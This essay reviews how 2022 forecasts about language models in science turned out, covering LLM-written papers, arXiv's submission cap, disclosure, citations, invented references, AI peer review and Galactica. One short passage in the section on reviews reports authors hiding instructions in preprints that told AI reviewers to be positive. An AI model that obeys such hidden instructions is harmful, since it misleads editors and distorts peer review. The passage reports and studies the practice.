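Okerlund and colleagues thought even native English speakers might use LLMs for "materials and methods, and parts of introductions and conclusions". They were right about introductions and conclusions. In December 2025, 59% of passages from introductions showed signs of LLM use, as did 68% of passages from discussion sections, where biomedical authors usually put their conclusions. Methods sections had the lowest share, at 32%.

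One possible reason is that a methods section consists of exact quantities and procedures that only the authors know. It also has little room for words like "crucial", so the measurement may miss some of the editing there. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in computer science, using the technique they had applied to press releases and consumer complaints. By September 2024, LLMs had substantially changed about 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts, compared with 7.7% in mathematics.

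That technique compares real papers with text researchers have an LLM write, so the result depends on which model and instructions they choose. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two groups studying the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 got estimates of 18% and 35%. The differences between sections and fields are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

Review articles, which summarise other people's research, also fit the forecast. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) reports that a commercial detector flagged 20% of computer science review articles from 2023 to 2025 as machine-written, compared with 11.4% of other papers in the field. Overall, scientists did hand over the more generic writing, on a much larger scale than the forecast's "might" suggested.

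### The fields that changed most

Counts of LLM-related words don't support the forecast that fields which study texts would change most. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that use of these words grew fastest in science and engineering, and much more slowly in the social sciences, arts and humanities. Some growth rates are huge because the words were rare before. In mathematics, "delve" became more than 30 times as common but still appeared in only 0.72% of papers. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), which covers 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI, found the highest use in social sciences, electronic engineering and environmental science.

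These studies only measure how people write, but Okerlund and colleagues' forecasts were mainly about how people do research. They expected LLMs to let historians summarise whole genres and to free social scientists from labelling interviews and posts by hand. The second prediction came true quickly. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks, and cost about a thirtieth as much. Okerlund's team had named Mechanical Turk as an earlier technology that changed social science, but it became less useful as a source of human answers because many of its workers began to use LLMs for their tasks.

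Okerlund and colleagues reasoned that language models would matter most to people who study text, because the models are trained on text. The forecast was partly right, since text-based research changed in the way they described, but mathematics and computer science have changed more. AI now produces original results in both fields, where programs and proofs are also text and a computer can check whether they are correct.

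### English and the number of papers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether LLMs help people publish more. The study covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024, drawn from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The researchers dated each author's adoption of LLMs to the author's first paper with clear signs of LLM use, then compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had not adopted LLMs.

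Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to the other authors. Authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia gained most, with rises of 43% on arXiv and about 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the rise ranged from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN.

These figures probably overstate the effect. The more papers an author posts in a year, the more likely the detector is to flag at least one, so the apparent moment of adoption will tend to fall in a productive period, whatever made that period productive. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have proved cause and effect. This problem is less likely to explain why Asian authors gained more than others, since it affects every group. They also guessed who was a native speaker from names and institutions, which must have misclassified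 many people.

Bekkerman and colleagues looked at total output instead, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Growth sped up after 2022 in computer science and physics, but outside Asia it was marginal in mathematics. The number of biomedical papers jumped in 2023, especially in Asia, but this was probably a recovery from the pandemic.

The forecast that non-native speakers would publish more was therefore right for preprints. But Okerlund and colleagues had specified top journals, where the evidence is thin. Kobak and colleagues found an excess of 7 percentage points in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* in 2024, compared with 25 in the MDPI journal *Sensors*. Selective journals take longer to publish, so many of their 2024 papers were written before LLMs were common, and their authors may also edit more carefully.

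The Michigan team was wrong about which non-Americans would benefit most. They expected LLMs to be particularly useful to scholars from Commonwealth countries whose English differed only slightly from the standard, because they thought the models would handle other languages badly. In 2025, estimated use was highest in South Korea (85%), China (82%) and Taiwan (80%), while Britain (28%) had the lowest among the 20 countries with the most papers. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers contained far fewer of the marker words than papers from other countries, but by 2025 the difference had almost disappeared.

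Polished English becomes a weaker sign of a paper's quality as more people can produce it. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of writing by the length of its sentences and words. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or at a conference among preprints without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among preprints with them. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Okerlund and colleagues did not anticipate that newcomers could lose some of what they gained from better English if busy editors respond by relying more on an author's reputation or university.

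### arXiv's limit on submissions

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives arXiv's own figures on the growth in papers.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions to arXiv took about eight years to double, then two years to double again. Submissions in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 requests for help from arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. Boboris says AI tools are contributing to the increase. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold during the second doubling, partly because many more people now study AI.

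On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once, with rejected papers counting towards the total. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures. The biologist Prachee Avasthi objects that how much science enters the record will now depend on how much time moderators have. Avasthi (2026) argues that someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory can finish a real project in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results.

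The limit did not immediately reduce total submissions, which rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, but a cap on individuals can't reduce submissions much if most of the growth comes from people who submit only one or two papers a month.

An earlier restriction also had limited reach. Since autumn 2025, arXiv has accepted computer science review articles and position papers only after peer review. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* found that most machine-written papers are of other kinds, which are less likely to be machine-written but much more numerous.

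Okerlund and colleagues at Michigan discussed LLMs as a possible solution to the shortage of reviewers. In practice, LLMs also made the shortage worse by helping authors produce more papers to review, which would have surprised the Michigan team. *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) describes the wider debate about low-quality papers.

### Disclosure and authorship

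Okerlund and colleagues expected scholars and journals to develop conventions about whether and how to use LLMs, and how to document that use. They compared LLMs to Wikipedia, which many scholars use to learn about a topic but can't cite in serious work. They also expected disputes about who had really written a paper.

By the end of January 2023, *Science* had banned text from LLMs. That year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had also banned it, except in papers that studied such text. *Science* later allowed LLM text if authors declared it, and most large publishers now have a similar rule.

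Many authors ignore these rules. The American Association for Cancer Research, which requires disclosure, checked submissions to its journals with a commercial detector. It found machine-written text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024, but fewer than a quarter of the authors had disclosed using AI.

Disclosure of AI use has become more common in mathematics, and by late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Counts of LLM-related words had given almost no hint of this, and Bekkerman and colleagues found that wording changed least in mathematics. Word counts detect help with prose, but they miss what may be the more important kind of use, in which a mathematician uses a model to find an argument or check a proof and then writes the paper alone.

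Mathematicians are still arguing about what AI disclosure to require. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes checking every new paper in two arXiv categories for statements about AI during a week in September, and writing politely to authors about their duty to report their methods. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences should make detailed disclosure compulsory. The essay begins with an example disclosure that names the model Kretschmer used and lists its tasks, such as searching for legal precedents and recalling forgotten words.

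The forecast about authorship also came true, though the dispute now goes beyond the generic passages the Michigan team had in mind. Quanta Magazine reports that thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

### Correlations in public health data

The forecast about correlations came from two trends already present in 2022. Scientists could search huge datasets for patterns without starting from a hypothesis, and their careers depended on publishing often. Okerlund and colleagues expected LLMs to add to these trends, and warned that many of the new findings would be false unless statistical methods changed.

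The problem is easy to show with numbers. By the usual standard, a test will report a link between two unrelated things 5% of the time. A survey that records 20 habits and 50 illnesses allows 1,000 comparisons:

False links expected = 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

Someone who publishes each of these as a separate paper, without mentioning the other comparisons, can produce 50 worthless articles that each look sound.

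Tulsi Suchak, Matt Spick and colleagues (*PLOS Biology*, 2025) found a surge of papers that fit this description. They searched for articles that linked one factor to one illness using the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, an American government survey whose data anyone can download, and found 341. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to early October. They rechecked 28 of the links, all involving depression, and only 13 were still statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Many papers also used only some years of the survey without explaining why.

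The forecast was right that such papers would multiply but partly wrong about the cause. The rise began in 2022, when almost nobody had ChatGPT, so LLMs can't have started it. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent or worthless papers, can produce such articles from a template, using ready-made software for the statistics. LLMs probably helped from 2023 by writing original-sounding text around each result, but nobody has measured how much they contributed.

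Bekkerman and colleagues found no general decline in scientific writing after 2022. Most of the trends they measured continued, and papers in every field used a growing proportion of scientific terms. But their measures would not reveal a decline caused by formulaic health papers, which have all the usual sections, plenty of references and the right vocabulary.

### Citations

Okerlund and colleagues expected LLMs to "reduce citations overall" because a scientist might ask a model what was known about a subject and treat its answer as general knowledge that needed no reference. They thought this would hurt marginalized researchers, who already struggled to get credit. They compared this to the pandemic, when scientists in poorer countries feared that wealthier colleagues would use their data on new variants without citing them.

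Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average number of references per paper instead rose from 2015 to 2025 in all five disciplines they studied. Growth seems to have levelled off in computer science and physics and accelerated in the health and life sciences. They suggest that biomedical researchers had begun to use LLMs to search the literature, which is plausible but untested. Some scientists surely take ideas from chatbots without citing the source, but not enough to reverse the trend. The forecast was wrong about the direction of change, even allowing for references made up by LLMs.

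The models of 2022 could not identify the sources of what they wrote, but the team also expected that if later models could, they would favour papers that were already highly cited. Andres Algaba and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers. It made roughly 275,000 suggestions, and those that matched real papers were more skewed towards highly cited work than the references scientists had chosen themselves.

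However, scientists who used LLMs did not cite famous work more. Kusumegi and colleagues compared scientists' reference lists before and after LLM adoption. Relative to other authors, adopters cited work that was about four and a half months younger and had slightly fewer citations, and they were 12% more likely to cite books. Younger papers have had less time to collect citations, which could explain some of the difference in citation counts.

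Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar pattern in what people read. They had records of 246 million visits to papers on arXiv, including which search engine each reader came from. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, while Google had nothing comparable in wide use. After the change, Bing's users opened books 26% more often than the comparison with Google's users would predict, and the papers they opened were newer and less cited.

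The two results may differ because Algaba's team asked the model to answer from memory, and a model recalls famous papers best. Bing's chatbot searched the web, and its users then chose what to open. The records on users end in June 2024, before AI companies released tools that write a whole literature review with references. If scientists accept those references without checking them, their citations could shift toward the papers that models tend to cite.

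Okerlund and colleagues thought such habits would reinforce existing biases in research. In 2026 Qianyue Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* that research using AI covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics than other research, but their data cover decades of machine learning, most of it before LLMs. Bekkerman and colleagues looked for a change after 2022 by measuring the overlap in vocabulary between randomly paired papers. Computer science had been narrowing steadily since long before ChatGPT. Biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but most of this effect disappeared once they removed 105 standard phrases, such as those in licences and lists of authors' roles.

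### Reviews written with AI

Journals usually ask two or three unpaid experts to judge each paper, and editors struggle to find them. Okerlund and colleagues expected publishers, research funders and patent offices to consider using LLMs as reviewers. They also predicted a revolt against this, based on the history of the US Patent Office. In 1836 Congress replaced the clerks who handled applications with examiners trained in science and engineering. The new examiners found that very few inventions deserved a patent, and patent agents and lawyers protested until the office lowered its standards. The team concluded that powerful professions resist evaluation systems that outsiders impose on them.

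LLMs entered peer review mostly through the reviewers themselves. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that LLMs had substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at four recent AI conferences, but they found no similar rise in LLM use in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, checked all 75,800 reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. It classified about 16,000 (21%) as entirely machine-written and found some sign of AI in more than half. These figures are probably higher than in most other fields because the reviewers are AI researchers.

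Some conferences also ran official trials. At ICLR in 2025, an AI system read thousands of randomly chosen reviews and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers, such as replacing a vague criticism with a specific one. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each paper an extra review written by an AI, clearly labelled and without a score. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy, but not on every measure.

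Other institutions banned reviewers from using generative AI. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of medical research, told reviewers not to use it when reviewing grant applications, mainly because they would be sharing confidential text with a company. The American Association for Cancer Research introduced a ban in late 2023. The share of its reviews with detectable AI text then fell by half, but more than doubled within months.

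For its 2026 conference, ICML asked reviewers which of two policies on LLM use they preferred, then assigned each reviewer to one. The first policy prohibited LLMs, while the second allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organisers hid instructions in the papers telling LLMs to include particular phrases in their reviews. This caught hundreds of reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs, and the conference rejected nearly 500 papers they had submitted. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei* had already found 17 preprints in which authors had hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive.

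### Novelty and trust

Okerlund and colleagues expected LLM reviews to be conservative because models learn from old texts. They thought a model would review well in fields with settled methods, but would apply rigid standards and fail to recognise truly new work. They pointed to American ethics boards, whose narrow definitions of risk and benefit had become obstacles for researchers.

Some evidence supports this. Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments on several thousand papers with those of human reviewers. GPT-4's comments covered many of the same points, but the humans were about 11 times more likely to comment on the novelty of the research. More recent models may do better.

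But AI-assisted reviews have also been generous, which most people wouldn't expect from a conservative reviewer. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues studied papers at ICLR's 2024 conference that had received both an AI-assisted review and an ordinary one. When the scores differed, the AI-assisted review more often gave the higher one. Borderline papers with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. Nobody has published a large test of whether AI reviewers give lower scores than people do to papers that later turn out to be important, so the forecast can't be properly judged yet.

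Scientists are divided over AI reviews. In a survey of more than 5,000 researchers that *Nature* published in 2025, most thought it was wrong to have AI write the first draft of a review. In a survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers later that year, 53% of those who reviewed papers said they had used AI to help. Reviewers can use a tool for their own work and still object, without contradiction, when someone else uses it to judge them. The forecast of distrust was partly right, but the distrust did not stop reviewers from using LLMs or cause the general crisis of credibility the Michigan team described.

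| Claim | Verdict | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs will write the generic parts of papers | Right | |
| Fields that study texts will change most | Partly right | Size |
| Authors who are not native English speakers will publish more | Right for preprints | |
| Commonwealth scholars will benefit particularly | Wrong | Actor |
| Journals will need rules on disclosure | Right | |
| Articles reporting mere correlations will multiply | Partly right | Actor |
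| Papers will contain fewer citations | Wrong | Direction |
| LLMs will favour famous papers | Right when they answer from memory | |
| LLM users will cite famous papers more | Wrong up to mid-2024 | Direction |
| Institutions will consider LLMs as reviewers | Right | |
| LLM reviews will be conservative | Not scorable | No test on work that proved important |
| Scientists will distrust LLM reviews | Partly right | Size |

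## Galactica and the warnings of fake science, 2022

Okerlund and colleagues published their forecasts about scientific papers seven months before most scientists could try a language model. On November 15, 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model built for scientists, with a website where anyone could use it. Meta took the website down two days later after scientists complained that the model made things up. ChatGPT came out two weeks after that. The brief argument over Galactica produced two sets of forecasts that seemed to contradict each other.

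### What Meta promised

Galactica learned mainly from 48 million scientific papers, along with textbooks, encyclopedias and databases of proteins and chemicals. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Galactica* that scientists needed such a model because they could no longer keep up with the scientific literature. In May 2022, arXiv alone received 516 papers a day. Search engines could find papers, but people still had to read them and organise their contents. The team thought a language model could write literature reviews and lecture notes, and perhaps find links between separate lines of research. They called this "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge" and expected language models to become a valuable tool for exploring the literature "in coming years".

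Meta promoted Galactica as a model that could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and more, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023).

The developers knew about the weakness that ended the demonstration. They wrote that a model may blend pieces of information, that people would need some assurance that its output was correct, and that larger models would probably still have to look up detailed facts. They left checking output and looking up facts to future work, so the public website did neither.

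### What the critics expected

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tried Galactica and got references to papers that did not exist. "This text will slip into real scientific submissions," Black wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Black expected the text to be wrong or biased and hard to detect. Black also expected researchers to receive citations for papers they had never written, and other authors to copy those citations into their own work.

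The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned of a "tipping point in a gigantic increase in the flow of misinformation". He had asked Galactica for a Wikipedia article about himself and judged 85% of it false. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* raised the possibility of fake papers being produced in bulk, but noted that such papers already existed.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Galactica was a convenience, like a driving assistant in a car, and that real articles written with its help would still contain new science. A year later Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that the company had "probably misjudged" what people would expect from a research project. She also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models.

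### Why a language model invents references

Galactica's developers put special markers around every reference in the training papers. When a user supplied a sentence followed by the marker that opens a reference, the model would continue with a title and an author. The team tested this on 1,869 passages from arXiv papers. The largest model gave the right paper 36.6% of the time, while the best of three conventional search programs was right 8.2% of the time. The team concluded that language models might one day replace search.

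The two methods in that comparison fail differently. A search program chooses from a list of real papers, so even its wrong answers exist. Galactica composed a title piece by piece, so it could produce one that belonged to no real paper. The test did not count how many of Galactica's wrong answers were invented.

A model can reproduce a reference accurately if the reference appeared often enough in its training data. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on computer science papers and found that it recalled the details almost word for word once a paper had about 1,000 citations. For less famous papers, the model fills the gaps with likely names and words. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), examines one made-up reference. Its three authors are real psychologists who have published together,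 and its title uses words from their real titles. The volume and page numbers are plausible. The DOI, the code that identifies a publication, starts the way the journal's real codes do, but it doesn't link to anything.

A model could also admit that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers train and grade models in a way that discourages this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects *p* points from guessing, so it should always guess. If the test takes away *k* points for a wrong answer, then:

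Expected score from guessing = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the most widely used tests to adopt this kind of scoring.

Newer models are not reliably better at citing real papers from memory. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Isabel Wilder found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Naser asked ten later models, many of them small and cheap, for references in four fields. The share that Naser could not match to a real paper ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor. Every model did worse when asked for recent papers than when asked for classic ones. Naser's rates are slightly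 too high, because a check of 75 unmatched references found that eight were real.

The main improvement since 2022 has come from retrieval, in which a program searches for papers and the model writes from the results. *OpenScholar* (2024) reports that GPT-4, when asked for up-to-date literature without retrieval, invented references in 78–90% of cases. Models with retrieval can still make a subtler error, citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which the source supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

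### Invented references in published papers

Black's forecast about references is unusually easy to check, because anyone can look up whether a paper exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure journals, so the researchers counted only failures above the pre-ChatGPT rate, much as Kobak and colleagues had done with words.

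By this measure, the share of invented references in August 2025 was 0.27% in biomedical journals, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections studied would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM use also had more invented references, which supports the view that LLMs caused most of the rise.

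Other researchers counted affected papers instead. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched 2.5 million biomedical papers and reported the results in a letter in *The Lancet*, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *Nature* and the company Grounded AI sampled about 4,000 publications from five large publishers and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers three language processing conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses a company's count for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

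| Publications checked | Share with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, 2023 | 0.04% |
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.2% |
| Biomedical papers, first seven weeks of 2026 | 0.4% |
| Five large publishers, 2025 | 1.6% |
| Three language-processing conferences, 2024 | 0.3% |
| Three language-processing conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 1.1% |

All the comparisons over time show a steep rise, but the levels are uncertain. Topaz's team found 4,046 invented references in more than three years of papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the study. (Retraction Watch printed 4,406, apparently by mistake.) Zhao and colleagues estimated about twice that number for biomedical journals in August 2025 alone. One likely reason for the difference is that Topaz's team confirmed that each reference was invented and left out the roughly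 one in four that lacked a usable identifier. A reader of Retraction Watch pointed out this exclusion, which probably removed the references most likely to be false.

Black was also right that researchers would get credit for papers they never wrote. One invented reference credited Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, which reports on fraud and error in science. Zhao and colleagues matched some names in invented references to real researchers, who had 69% more publications than researchers credited in comparable real references. Valid references in the same papers also skewed towards prominent authors. Earlier data, ending in mid-2024, showed no such tendency among scientists who used LLMs, so the Michigan team's forecast about famous papers may yet come true.

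The forecast that false references would spread from paper to paper also has some support. Google Scholar contains a growing number of entries for papers that other papers cite but nobody can find. Authors may have copied these references from one another, or similar models may have generated the same false reference for different authors.

### Whether journals catch them

Referees rarely noticed invented references. Three to five experts had reviewed each of the 53 affected NeurIPS papers. Zhao and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references and found that 85% of the invented references remained.

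Grounded AI's software, however, flags about ten times as many problems in manuscripts that publishers receive as in papers they publish, which suggests that journals stop most of them. Both findings can be true, because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that a journal accepted. Their sample would not include manuscripts that editors rejected for false references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of false references.

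Editors disagree about what to do when a published paper contains a false reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract every such paper, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers and would check more carefully if they faced retraction. Topaz would retract a paper only when the false references matter to its conclusions, as in one paper where 18 of the 30 references were false. In 91% of the affected papers, only one or two references were false, and Topaz thinks many of these were honest mistakes. But review articles, whose conclusions depend entirely on other papers, had a 57% higher rate of invented references than other types of paper.

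### Fake papers before and after ChatGPT

An invented reference in a genuine study is a much smaller problem than a study that never took place. Fake studies were already common when Galactica appeared. *Tortured phrases* (2021), by Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov, describes papers that called artificial intelligence "counterfeit consciousness" and a workflow engine a "work process motor". Their writers had apparently run existing text through software that swaps words for synonyms. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) explains that this hides copying from plagiarism checks. Cabanac's team searched the literature for 30 of the phrases in May 2021, more than a year before Galactica. They also suspected that some authors had used language models, and found references to papers that did not exist.

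The same problem has since affected Cabanac. Naddaf and Quill report that in early 2026 a dental journal article cited a garbled version of the 2021 preprint, with *Nature* as its publisher and a false DOI. An author said an LLM had suggested the reference.

Warnings about paper mills also came before ChatGPT. In June 2022 the Committee on Publication Ethics and STM, a publishers' association, reported that 2% to 46% of submissions at the journals they examined were suspected fakes, and that the numbers threatened to overwhelm many editors. This forecast was better founded than any about Galactica because it extended a trend that publishers had measured. The growth in suspected paper mill articles started long before scientists had chatbots. In 2025 Reese Richardson and colleagues reported in *PNAS* that the number of these articles had been doubling about every 18 months, while the whole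 literature took about 15 years to double.

Retractions are a poor measure of fake science from LLMs because they mostly reflect what publishers did about old papers. Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record at the time. Over 8,000 came from Hindawi, a Wiley subsidiary, and most of those had appeared before ChatGPT. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in Topaz's study. Using retractions as the measure would therefore attribute older fakes to LLMs and miss most of the false references that LLMs wrote.

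LLMs probably help paper mills by producing fluent text that needs no disguise. If so, tortured phrases will become rarer, and screening software that looks for them will catch fewer fakes. Naddaf and Quill found it unclear how much paper mills contribute to invented references. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that mills are not the main source. Most of the rise in untraceable references came from papers where they made up only a small share of the citations, and papers with mostly untraceable references remained rare. However, a careful paper mill could cite only real papers, so this evidence can't show how many whole studies are fake.

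The best contrary evidence comes from a publisher who reviewed his own predictions. In May 2023, Ian Mulvany of the medical publisher BMJ told its board that language models might bring a flood of fake papers. In *GenAI just over a year on*, Mulvany (2024) reported that BMJ had seen none from these tools and that other science publishers had seen relatively few. He credited the quality of BMJ's journals, and thought the tools had greatly helped authors whose first language was not English. However, he could count only the fakes that had been detected, and he was writing in July 2024, around the time invented references began to rise steeply. His explanation about journal quality does fit later evidence, since Zhao and colleagues found markedly lower rates of invented references in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals. Among journals between the top and bottom tenths, influence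 made no consistent difference.

### Meta's promise

Galactica correctly answered 20.4% of the questions in MATH, a set of school competition problems. Taylor and colleagues suspected that language models could in principle solve such tasks, and models have since proved new theorems.

The forecast about literature was right as well. Scientists increasingly use language models to search for papers, write reviews of them and format bibliographies, and the invented references are themselves a trace of this. Let *s* be the share of references that authors take from a model, *f* the share of those that the model invents, and *c* the share of inventions that somebody removes before publication. Then:

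Invented share = *s* × *f* × (1 − *c*)

In experiments between 2023 and 2025, models invented at least about 20% of the references they supplied. At a rate of 20%, and if authors removed none of the inventions, the 0.27% of references in biomedical journals that are invented would mean that authors took 1.4% of their references from models. If they removed nine inventions in ten, the figure would be 13.5%. Models with search invent fewer references, which would raise the estimate further. This is only a rough guide, because nobody has measured what share of the inventions authors remove, but it suggests that authors take far more real references from models than the number of invented ones that reach print.

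Meta's larger claim, that models might replace the whole system of storing and searching for papers, was only partly right, because the tools that work best for scientific literature combine a model with a search engine.

| Forecast | Verdict | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Models will help scientists explore the literature (Meta) | Right | |
| Models will solve mathematical problems (Meta) | Right | |
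| Models will replace search (Meta) | Partly right | Size |
| False text and references will enter real papers (Black) | Right | |
| Researchers will get credit for papers they never wrote (Black) | Right | |
| Misinformation will increase gigantically (Marcus), judged on references | Partly right | Size |
| Fake papers will flood science (other critics) | Not scorable | No count of undetected fakes |

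### How the benefit produced the harm

The critics' forecast depended on Meta's, although the two sides treated them as rivals. Authors paste in a model's references only if they find the model useful, so a tool nobody wanted would have polluted the scientific literature very little. Black thought Galactica was no use even as a writing aid. If that had been true of language models in general, the invented references would have stayed on a demonstration website.

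Meta's publicity, by contrast, forecast wide adoption but not the harm that the model's errors could cause. If millions of scientists used such models, even a low rate of invented references would put many false ones into print. Anyone who expected adoption on that scale, whether they believed Meta or criticized it, therefore had a strong reason to build reference checkers at once. The Decoder noted that same week that withdrawing one model could not solve the problem, because it expected researchers to turn to general language models, which might be even less accurate.

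Taylor and colleagues had called a way of verifying output "critical". References are not especially difficult to verify, because databases of real papers already exist, but publishers still took years to start checking them. Frontiers now screens manuscripts with its own software, and IOP Publishing uses software from Grounded AI. In May 2026, three and a half years after Galactica, PLOS told Retraction Watch that it was "exploring options".

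## Forecasts with probabilities: the 2022 tournament and surveys

Unlike Meta and Galactica's critics, the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave numerical forecasts. The contest ran online from June to October 2022, shortly before Galactica's release. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, published scores for the first 38 questions in September 2025. Two other sets of forecasts from the period help to interpret those scores. One comes from a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt started in 2021, and the other from a survey of AI researchers in the summer of 2022. In all three, people underestimated what language models would soon be able to do.

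### How the tournament worked

About half of the participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The organisers wanted to see whether the two groups could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future.

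*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then superforecasters discussed theirs with each other, and experts did the same. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. There were 59 questions, many about several dates, which is probably why the Institute counts 172. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on them.

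The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accurate predictions about that year, so for dates after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also guess what the other participants will predict and earn more for guessing well. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring, but Hadshar, in a summary written with the Institute, notes that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. They may have already known one another's opinions, because they are a small community that often discusses forecasts.

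The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About half of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, dealt with only a small fraction of the participants but met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also said that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, and that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype.

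### Four surprises in AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI ability.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
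| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
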